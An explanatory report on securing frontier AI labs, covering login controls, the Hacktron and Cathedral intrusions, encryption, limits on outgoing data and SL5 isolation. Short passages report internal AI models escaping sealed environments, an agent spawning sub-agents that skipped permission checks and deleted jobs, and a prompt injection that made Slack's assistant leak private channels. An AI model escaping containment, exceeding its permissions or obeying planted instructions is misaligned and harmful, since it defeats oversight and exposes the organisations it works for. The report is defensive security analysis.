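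An average reduction in risk does little for a company if the attacker can choose which account to attack. The company should therefore make strong authentication the default for every account and keep a short list of exceptions, each with an owner and an expiry date. Finding and deleting old accounts takes staff time, and it sometimes breaks a forgotten program that somebody still needs. Automated programs can't press a hardware key, so they need short-lived credentials. The Frontier Model Forum recommends avoiding static or persistent credentials generally and using phishing-resistant authentication. It also suggests extra measures, such as security keys, for the most privileged parts of a network.

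The test account gave the attackers control of an old **connected application**, a program that Microsoft had once granted wide permissions inside its corporate systems, and they needed those permissions to reach the executives' mailboxes. Such a program uses its own token instead of logging in as a person, so no one has to touch a key. Attackers can also trick an employee into approving a malicious application. FIDO2 doesn't prevent this, because the employee logs in on the genuine site with a genuine key and then grants the access voluntarily.

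A company can let only administrators approve new applications, limit what each application may do, and withdraw permissions that nobody has used for some months. Researchers will then have to wait for approval before they try a new tool. A list of approved tools would shorten the wait for most researchers.

**Session theft** happens after a successful login. Malware copies the session token from the browser, and the attacker uses it on another machine. A second factor did not stop the LastPass breach either, because the attackers struck after the engineer had passed that check. The option to trust a computer and skip the second factor next time can create a similar weakness. *Characteristics and Main Threats about Multi-Factor Authentication* (2022), a survey, describes a formal analysis by Jacomme and Kremer that included this option among the threats to Google's two-step login and to an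 earlier FIDO standard.

Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works. If sessions end 30 days after login and a thief steals a token at a random moment, it works for another 15 days on average. With one-day sessions, the average is 12 hours. But people have to log in 30 times as often, and malware that stays on the laptop can steal the next token. Where the software supports it, tying the session to a secret held in the device's hardware works better, because a copied token won't work on another device. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing who can reach the model weights, a company can require another touch of the security key even during an open session.

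### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through the company's public help forum, as they describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). The forum ran on Discourse, a widely used discussion program, and visitors could sign in with their OpenAI accounts. When someone uploaded a picture in a format common on iPhones, Discourse passed it to an image decoder with a security flaw. The decoder's developers had fixed the flaw the year before, but they had not labelled the change as a security fix, and the version on the forum's server did not include it.

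The researchers began examining the forum's image uploads on 23 July. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find and exploit the flaw, but could not make the attack work reliably. Claude Opus 5 came out the next day and produced a working version within about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. The researchers controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July.

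They then found a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several sites. With control of the forum, they could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in there, including several OpenAI employees. Those accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub, so the researchers proved their access by having it propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository. They stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, roughly 14 hours after the researchers' first report, and later paid them $6,500.

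The strength of the employees' logins made no difference. The nine-step attack that rootxharsh and colleagues describe involved no stolen password, fake login page or defeated second factor. Trent (2026) points out in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that an employee only had to have signed in to the forum at some point. OpenAI's description of its fix is consistent with this: a spokesman told CNA that the company had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Even if an employee had logged in securely with a hardware key, the forum would still have received a token that gave access to far more than the forum.

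The attack was also cheap. Trent puts the AI costs of Hacktron's whole campaign, which covered several other companies, at under $3,000. That is well within the $10,000 RAND allows for an operation by an individual professional hacker. However, the $3,000 excludes the time of three specialists who had been studying AI companies for months.

It is harder to judge how much a thief could have gained, because the researchers deliberately avoided reading sensitive code. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, OpenAI said that the repository holds neither model weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. But employees can also connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email, which often contain algorithmic insights that never reach a code repository.

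OpenAI could limit the forum's tokens to identifying visitors without inconveniencing anyone, because the forum needs nothing more. Employees could also use separate accounts for public sites, though they would have one more login to manage. Restricting the coding agent would disrupt work more. If an employee had to touch a security key before each change, an agent that works unattended for hours would spend much of that time waiting. A company could instead require a touch when an employee first connects the agent to a repository and once a day after that, and have a second person approve any change before it takes effect. The daily touch would limit how long a hijacked account stays useful, and the second approval would stop an intruder from altering the code, but the intruder could still read the code until the next touch was due.

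## What does end-to-end encryption protect, and what does it cost a company?

According to NDTV, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, a workplace chat service, and some employees feared that a determined outsider could find crucial information there. End-to-end encryption, the remaining item on Ladish and Heim's list of cheap controls, would hide employees' messages from the chat service. Signal, the best-known app of this kind, is free, but a company that can't read its own messages loses ways to find and investigate leaks.

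### Who holds the keys

Nearly every messaging service encrypts messages somehow. What matters is who can decrypt them.

| Kind of encryption | Who holds the keys | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The user's device and the service | Someone listening on the Wi-Fi or phone network | The service, and anyone who breaks into it |
| At rest | The service, or sometimes its customer | Someone who steals a disk | The service, and anyone with a valid login |
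| End-to-end | Only the participants' devices | Everyone between those devices, including the service | Anyone who controls a participant's device |

Ordinary workplace services combine the first two kinds. They can truthfully advertise that they encrypt all messages, even though their own servers can read every one.

### One message by two routes

Suppose a researcher describes a new training method in a chat channel with 40 colleagues. On an ordinary workplace service, someone could read the message at six points:

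1. On the researcher's laptop.
2. On the service's servers, which decrypt the message to index it for search and pass it on.
3. In the service's storage, where the service can use the keys whenever it needs to.
4. In the tools that let the company's administrators export messages.
5. In any connected application that has permission to read the channel, such as a meeting or sales tool.
6. On the laptops and phones of the 40 colleagues.

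AI assistants built into the service put the data on its servers at further risk. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes a flaw that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in 2024. Someone with an account in a workspace could plant instructions in a public channel, and Slack's assistant might follow them while answering a colleague's question about a private channel. If the colleague clicked a link in the answer, the private information went to the attacker. Slack fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

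Signal encrypts the message on the researcher's phone. In simplified form, the researcher's phone holds a secret number *a* and publishes *g*ᵃ, while a colleague's phone holds *b* and publishes *g*ᵇ. It is infeasible to work out either secret from its published value. Each phone raises the other's published value to the power of its own secret number, so both get *g*ᵃᵇ. The server passes on *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ but can't compute *g*ᵃᵇ from them.

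The phones turn this shared value into a first key and then derive a fresh key for each message, *K*ₙ₊₁ = H(*K*ₙ), where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. They delete each key after use, so a thief who steals today's key can't decrypt messages intercepted yesterday. The phones also regularly mix in new secrets, which stops the thief from decrypting later messages too, unless the thief still controls the phone.

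A dishonest server could give the researcher its own published value instead of the colleague's and read every message between them. Signal therefore shows each pair of users a "safety number" that they can compare in person, though most people probably never do.

With end-to-end encryption, the message can be read at only the first and last of the six points, meaning on the participants' phones and linked computers and in any backups or screenshots they make.

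### Ways to read an encrypted conversation

An attacker who controls the phone doesn't need to break the encryption. Ladish and Heim's example of a sophisticated attack, the Pegasus spyware, gave its operators full control of an iPhone, including its messages and microphone. They put its price in the millions of dollars, so only a well-funded attacker would use it to read one person's messages.

Attackers can read messages more cheaply by linking their own device to the victim's account. Signal lets people use their account on a computer by scanning a QR code with their phone. In February 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that several groups aligned with Russia were abusing this feature, mainly against Ukrainian soldiers and officials. The attackers disguised the codes as group invitations or security alerts. Anyone who scanned one gave the attackers a copy of every new message as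 it arrived, while the victim's phone kept working normally. Russian forces also linked their own devices to accounts on phones captured on the battlefield. Signal then added safeguards to the linking process. Users can also check their linked devices in the app's settings, which takes a few seconds.

End-to-end encryption doesn't protect messages from an outsider whom a participant lets into the conversation. In March 2025 the American national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. The encryption worked as designed, so the journalist received the plans along with everyone else in the group. An impostor who persuaded a group's administrator to admit him would also receive its messages.

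Encryption also doesn't hide everything about who spoke to whom. Signal keeps very little of this information. In response to a 2016 subpoena, it could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. Other end-to-end encrypted apps keep more, and a list of contacts can reveal a planned merger or a researcher's job search even if every message is unreadable. No app can protect speech from a microphone in the room, such as the recorder OpenAI found in a conference room in 2026.

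### What the telephone intrusions showed

In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telephone companies. The hackers took large numbers of call records, as well as the calls or texts of a much smaller group of people, mostly in government and politics. Ordinary calls and text messages can be intercepted inside a phone company's network, and customers had no way to fix that network.

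That December, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to assume that any communication between their mobile devices and internet services was at risk, and to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as Signal. An intruder in the phone company's network would then get scrambled data. CISA also recommended FIDO authentication instead of login codes sent by text message, which the same intruder could read.

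In November 2025 CISA updated this advice and warned that attackers were attacking the messaging apps themselves by using spyware, sending malicious linking codes and impersonating services such as Signal and WhatsApp. The targets were again mainly senior officials, along with civil society groups.

This is a strong argument against phone calls and text messages but a weak one against Slack. Slack messages are already encrypted when they cross the phone network, so Salt Typhoon could not have read them from inside a phone company. Moving from Slack to Signal adds protection against a break-in at the chat service or at something connected to it.

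### The 2023 intruder at OpenAI

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told Reuters, whose report NDTV carried, that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

How much end-to-end encryption would have helped depends on how the intruder got in, which nobody has published. If he broke into Slack's servers or a connected application, encryption would have kept him from reading the messages. If he stole an employee's Slack session, it would have made the theft harder, because he would also have had to take over a device or link a new one. If he already controlled an employee's laptop, it would not have protected the messages.

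The size of the audience was a bigger weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance each year of compromising any one member's device. They would then have about a 10% chance of being able to read a channel with ten members (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and over a 99% chance with 500 members, however well the app encrypts messages. Moving the details of GPT-4 into a small private channel, which Slack already offers, would have protected them against an intruder with one ordinary account.

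### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

The security start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in October 2026 while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned its AI agents on outside software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, and they found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

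Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. The exposed data included business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. TechRadar reported that the assurance about conversations covered employees' rather than customers', so it is unclear whether employees' conversations were safe too. Employees' conversations could well contain algorithmic insights.

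In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access that day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed repairs.

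Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American business, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Both had a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something significant and Anthropic could have done better, though he called connected third-party software a hard problem for every company.

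End-to-end encryption could have protected the Slack messages if a connected application was the way to them, because an application without a key can't read anything. It would have done much less for the meeting transcripts. Transcription software has to hear the meeting, so it must be a participant, and it then produces a readable document that somebody stores. Salary systems also need readable data to calculate pay. (Model weights pose a similar problem, since a server normally decrypts them to run the model.)

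Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) argues that every AI laboratory is really two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that handles payroll and chat with the same tools as any ordinary business. The systems Cathedral reached fit that description, but the two sides overlap, because Anthropic's researchers were discussing advanced models on Slack. A company can reduce this overlap by barring sales and personnel tools from research channels, which is somewhat less convenient and leaves the researchers' own chat unchanged.

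McLaughlin and Palazzolo (2025) reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack had stopped other software firms from searching or storing messages, even with the customer's permission. The headline presents this as a move against competitors, so a customer that wants protection should still review each application's permissions.

### What a company gives up

The most obvious loss is search. A new engineer on Slack can look up why a training run failed two years ago, but on Signal they would have to find someone who was in the group then and still has the messages. This would be a daily problem for a company that keeps research documentation in its chat.

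Security staff lose information as well. Many companies automatically scan messages for passwords and confidential files, which a service can't do if it can't read the messages. If a company suspects an engineer of passing on training methods, it can search the engineer's Slack messages without alerting the engineer. With Signal, it would need the engineer's phone or a colleague's. Old messages may show which secrets the engineer asked about and who supplied them, even though a careful spy won't contact a buyer through the company's chat. The company would still have its records of logins, downloads and network traffic.

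The law may also require a company to keep messages. In March 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for the antitrust litigation over its app store. Google's chat service deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. When Epic Games's case went to trial, Donato told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic that December, though it had plenty of other evidence. The judge in a separate case about Google's search business declined to punish the company for the same practice, but said he did not condone it.

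Google lost those messages through automatic deletion, and they were not end-to-end encrypted. A company can use Signal and keep its messages by turning off the disappearing-message setting. But the only copies will be on employees' phones, and lawyers will have to collect them from each person. Financial firms have stricter record-keeping duties. In September 2022 the American securities regulator announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business in personal texts and messaging apps that the firms did not archive.

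### Designs in between

Some workplace services let the customer hold the keys to stored messages. The service must request a key to decrypt them, and the company can log those requests or refuse them, for instance if it suspects that someone has broken into the service. The company can still search and archive its messages. But the service still reads messages in normal use, and an attacker who has hijacked an employee's session can read them too.

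A stricter version encrypts data on the employee's device, using keys from a server the company controls. Google offers this for email and documents. The provider can't read the contents, but the company can still decrypt them for an investigation or a court. Many of the provider's search and AI features stop working, and the key server becomes a very attractive target.

Adding an archive to Signal is risky because it can create a readable central copy of messages, which Signal was designed to avoid. TeleMessage sold an altered version of the app that sent a copy of each message to an archive, so that officials and companies could meet their record-keeping duties. In May 2025 a hacker broke into TeleMessage's systems and obtained some customers' messages.

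**Short retention** works with any service. Suppose a channel receives 200 messages a day. After three years, an intruder who gets in for one day can copy about 219,000 messages. If the company deletes everything after 90 days, the intruder gets 18,000, or 92% fewer. An intruder who stays for months will collect new messages as they arrive, so deletion mainly limits the damage from short break-ins. Staff have to move anything worth keeping into a document with its own access controls. The company also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular people as soon as it expects a lawsuit. Google left this to its employees.

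### Where the return is high

End-to-end encryption is well worth using for conversations that would otherwise take place by phone call or text message, including those with executives, travelling staff and contacts outside the company. The company couldn't search those calls and texts anyway, so it loses almost nothing by encrypting them. Journalists at The Washington Post already worked roughly this way when hackers broke into the newspaper's email in 2025. According to The CyberWire, staff said they seldom put sensitive information in email, and used Slack with each other and Signal with sources.

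End-to-end encryption also helps during a break-in. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Lapsus$, the group that stole data from Nvidia, had joined its victims' crisis calls and read their internal chats to follow the response. Before any break-in, a security team should therefore set up a Signal group that doesn't depend on the company's login system, and check the group's members and their linked devices. The team can copy important decisions into the company's records afterwards.

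End-to-end encryption is much less worthwhile for everyday research chat. RAND's level 2 for insights requires secure, encrypted channels but not specifically end-to-end encryption, so a well-run workplace service can qualify, which seems reasonable at that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that specialists rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, and encryption does little about an employee who talks too freely. Most companies would gain more from smaller channels, fewer connected applications and shorter retention. A small team working on an especially valuable method might still choose end-to-end encryption, provided that it keeps its lasting records elsewhere and the company can accept being unable to search the team's chat.

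## How can model weights be kept from leaving, and what does that cost?

End-to-end encryption can't protect model weights in use, because the server that runs the model has to read them. Companies instead restrict where the weights are kept, who can access them and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. These controls cost more than software updates or security keys. The strictest would change how researchers work and how many customers a company could serve.

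### Fewer copies, fewer ways in

A company can't protect copies of its model weights that it has lost track of. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out at SL2. Moving the weights to servers hardly disrupts work, since a laptop can't run a frontier model. Finding every copy is harder, because training runs save intermediate versions and teams copy them for tests.

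Most employees can work through an interface that can't return the weight file, but people who retrain a model or study its internals need more access. The company can build them tools that return particular measurements, but someone has to extend the tools whenever a researcher wants a new measurement.

**Two-person approval** prevents an employee, or anyone who has hijacked an employee's account, from opening the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires automatically. If 40 people each make one request a day, and a colleague spends five minutes checking each request, the checks take more than three hours of staff time a day. The delays are probably worse, because an engineer repairing a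 failed training run at 3 a.m. has to wait if no colleague is awake to approve the request.

An intruder who controls the approval software could bypass the second person, so a company may prefer to split the decryption key, *K*. The company generates a random string *A* of the same length as *K* and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One person holds *A* and another holds *B*. Together they can recover the key, because *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*, but either string alone looks random. Splitting the key doesn't help if the second person approves every request without reading it, or if the two people work together.

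Anthropic uses an approved-software list on employees' devices, and claims only that it helps block less sophisticated malware. The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter about servers that hold weights. It requires all code there to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, and it bans interactive programming. Researchers studying a model's internals usually run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the code. If every change needed testing and a signature, an afternoon's work could take days.

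### The arithmetic of outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave makes model weights slow to steal, because the files are large. Copying a file of *S* bytes over a link that carries *R* bits per second takes at least 8*S*/*R* seconds. At one gigabit per second, copying two terabytes takes at least 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At one megabit per second, it takes at least 185 days.

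| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights stored less precisely | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| 10,000 transcripts of the model's work, at 20 kilobytes each | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.08 seconds |

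Size protects weights but not ideas. A limit slow enough to delay the ten-kilobyte description would also stop all useful work.

The transcripts matter because a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding. The copy would normally be worse than the original, but no limit on outgoing data would prevent distillation.

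A thief can also shrink the weights by rounding each number, as in the second row of the table, though this makes the model somewhat worse. A company with ten outgoing links has to limit their combined rate, because if it allows one megabit per second on each, a thief can send out the full weights in 18.5 days.

A patient attacker could wait even 185 days, since RAND assumes that the most capable states can spend several years on one operation. By then the company may have a better model, but the old one could still be dangerous. The delay is most useful if somebody is watching the traffic. Anthropic's limits were still preliminary in May 2025, and it hoped eventually to lower them enough that it would very probably catch a thief before the copy was complete. It has not published the rate. To set the limits, its staff also had to work out where data was leaving their systems, which made them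 better at detecting intruders.

Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware device to enforce the limit on outbound data, because an intruder with administrator privileges can change a software setting. They leave each company to choose the rate. If copying *S* bytes of weights should take at least *T* seconds, the maximum rate is *R* = 8*S*/*T* bits per second. For two terabytes to take at least a year, the limit would be about half a megabit per second.

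Such a limit would make it very hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data. The draft requires encrypted drives for large transfers. A courier who delivers two terabytes in a day matches a link of 185 megabits per second. That is fast enough for moving a finished model but far too slow for machines that exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

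### Why customers limit isolation

A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a link limited to one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the link can serve about 625 people at a time, which would be enough for a research team. Serving 625,000 people at a time would take a gigabit per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the full weights in 4.4 hours.

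The company can narrow this gap by sending only the final answer, without the model's much longer reasoning, and by rejecting traffic that doesn't look like an answer. It can also spread customers over many sites with a low limit at each, but then each site holds a copy of the weights. Anthropic already sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

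RAND noted in 2024 that commercial models must be available online at all times. In her talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at all at SL5.

### Encryption during computation

Encryption on a disk or cable ends when a chip decrypts the weights to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the host computer may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this, in four steps:

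1. The AI chip starts up, takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.
2. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the host computer can't read.

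An intruder who takes over the host then sees only encrypted data. But when a job crashes, engineers can't look at the memory either, and every software update changes the fingerprint and needs fresh approval.

Today's chips provide only some of the protections needed to keep model weights from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor to keep memory separate and to check code, and that commercial suppliers don't promise protection against physical attacks. A compromised host might also run approved operations in an unapproved order that gradually leaks the weights. Chip designers can't add the missing protections to finished chips, so AI companies have to ask for them years ahead.

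Experts think protecting model weights is important but expensive. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects, which included shared guidance, incident response plans and specifications for simulated attacks. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks, so the ranking of that last project deserves some caution.

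### What the developers say they have built

Anthropic has published the most detail. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The more than 100 new controls included two-person approval, lists of approved software and preliminary limits on outbound data. 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

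ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion that same month, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The exclusion had applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now applies to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval is supposed to restrain these people, so Anthropic evidently did not trust it to stop a determined insider.

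In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls on weights and kept both exclusions. One control makes privileged users log in again every hour. Another rejects sensitive requests from outside approved networks, so a stolen session token would be useless on a thief's own computer. The August 2026 report repeated the list but hid caveats on six of the ten controls, according to rud.is. The report also acknowledged that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand a state with zero-day attacks.

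The same report shows how controls can fail on machines a company considers sensitive. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one agent deleted many jobs. It has since added blocks that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

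Outsiders can't easily judge any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources for containment and no measurable target. Anthropic's phrase "highly protected" could describe a limit of one megabit per second or a hundred.

Google DeepMind has mostly published targets. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level (SL) for each dangerous capability, but these recommendations don't show which controls Google has installed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of securing model weights, criticised the February 2025 version for recommending only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo objected that SL2 wouldn't protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. That version did recommend SL3 or SL4 for models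 that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Google published a third version in September 2025.

OpenAI has moved furthest towards isolation. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had begun to block outside connections by default, so that staff needed explicit approval for each one, and kept some technology on offline computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has gone further and now trains frontier models without live internet access, with the entire cluster cut off.

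OpenAI made this change to contain its own models after they broke into Hugging Face in July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then discovered that its models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments. A weakness that lets a model escape could also let a thief copy the weights out. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which is a better test of isolation than checking a diagram of the network.

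### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months. They are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. For a company starting from the basics, introducing them would be a large but ordinary project.

At SL4 the attacker is a state-sponsored team of perhaps 100 people, and a company should assume that they have zero-days for some of its software. It therefore can't rely on any single program to check approvals or limit traffic, and needs independent layers, the most important of them backed by hardware. For example, an intruder who defeats the approval system should still face a physical limit on outgoing data, and one who controls the host computer should find only encrypted weights. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were only finishing SL2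 or settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

The first draft of Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The whole research network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weights would be stored in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and with its own limits on outgoing data. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

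Researchers could work from an office in San Francisco, but only in a shielded room without phones, cameras or video calls. They would enter through double doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. They couldn't download a package or look something up online from the isolated network. Data from outside would wait in a staging area for screening, which would also delay security patches. To preserve some speed, the draft would allow AI models to write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

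Thiergart and colleagues want screening to catch data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, but admit that current methods don't work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo estimated that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He proposed that the American government own them and public-private partnerships run them, much like the national laboratories. The extra cost of security is smaller than his estimate, which includes working data centres that AI companies build anyway.

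Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that SL5 sites for running models could be built now from proven technology. They would use data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction, so prompts and answers would travel over separate connections. But limited connectivity and fixed software would make such sites unsuitable for most customers. RAND recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

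A company acting alone would lack some of what the draft calls for. The best encryption devices are available only to governments and their contractors, and the company's own security chief would certify the buildings. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models.

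### Build it now?

The main argument for starting now is that some of these measures take a long time to put in place. A company that discovers in 2028 that its new model is a strategic weapon can't get a different chip or a shielded building by the following month. Nevo adds that companies won't spend enough on security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and may lose ground to rivals if they slow their research to improve security. He therefore wants the government to develop the tools first and leave open whether anyone has to use them.

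Some sceptics, including a few of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, doubt that any of these controls would stop a leading state, and nobody has yet built an SL5 site and tested it against one. Thiergart and colleagues themselves aren't sure that companies can secure long-distance links against states, or vet staff adequately without government help. These doubts are mostly about whether the controls can guarantee protection. Even if the attacker sometimes succeeds, a physical limit that stretches a theft from an afternoon to half a year gives the defender far more chances to notice it.

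The objection that the weights aren't worth so much protection is harder to answer. According to the blog rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as the closely guarded Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief gains little from stealing Mythos 5. Thiergart replies to this kind of argument that sabotage becomes more tempting when two countries are closely matched, because a small setback could then decide who leads. That reply supports isolated networks and signed code, which make tampering harder, much more than it supports limits on outgoing data.

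How much protection is justified also depends on the model. Few companies could justify moving all their research into shielded rooms to protect a product that competitors will match within months. A model that can do most AI research by itself would be worth far more to a rival state, and Anthropic stated in its policy that it expected such a rapid acceleration of research to require protection against state-level theft. Companies can prepare for that case at moderate cost by writing security features into their next chip contracts and testing one small isolated site. Nevo also suggested starting with small pilot sites that only run finished models. In an emergency, these sites could house a model that a company discovered after training needed much stronger protection.

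## How far can research knowledge be restricted without slowing research?

A limit on outgoing data can hold back a weight file for months, but it doesn't stop a ten-kilobyte description of a training method. To protect algorithmic insights, a company has to limit who learns them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main way to do this. The experts they consulted strongly agreed, but disagreed about whether the strictest forms are worth the harm to research.

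### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data on another team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data. If the company has no restrictions, she asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. Level 1 adds stronger login and laptop security, but any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's credentials.

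Level 2 introduces an informal rule that people see only what they need. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the results vary with the data. She can do her job without the recipe. The rule depends mostly on managers' judgement and has little downside beyond some waiting. An attacker who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's files.

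At level 3 the company sets up formal compartments. Each has a list of members, its own confidentiality agreement and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. The login system checks membership. A member of the training compartment writes Dr. Chen a summary without the sensitive details and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. A spy who wanted secrets from many teams would have to make many such requests, and the pattern could expose them.

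Encryption enforces the boundaries at level 4. Each compartment has its own keys and key management system, so an intruder who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't read the training team's files. Two members of the training compartment must approve her request. Her copy of the summary carries a mark that identifies her as the recipient, and if she uses it in a new document, the operating system restricts where she can send that document too.

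At Level 5, nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and the teams work in separate shielded buildings. Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the training team. Her question goes to an administrator who isn't cleared to read technical material, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that separating people this way is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas.

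### What a smaller circle buys

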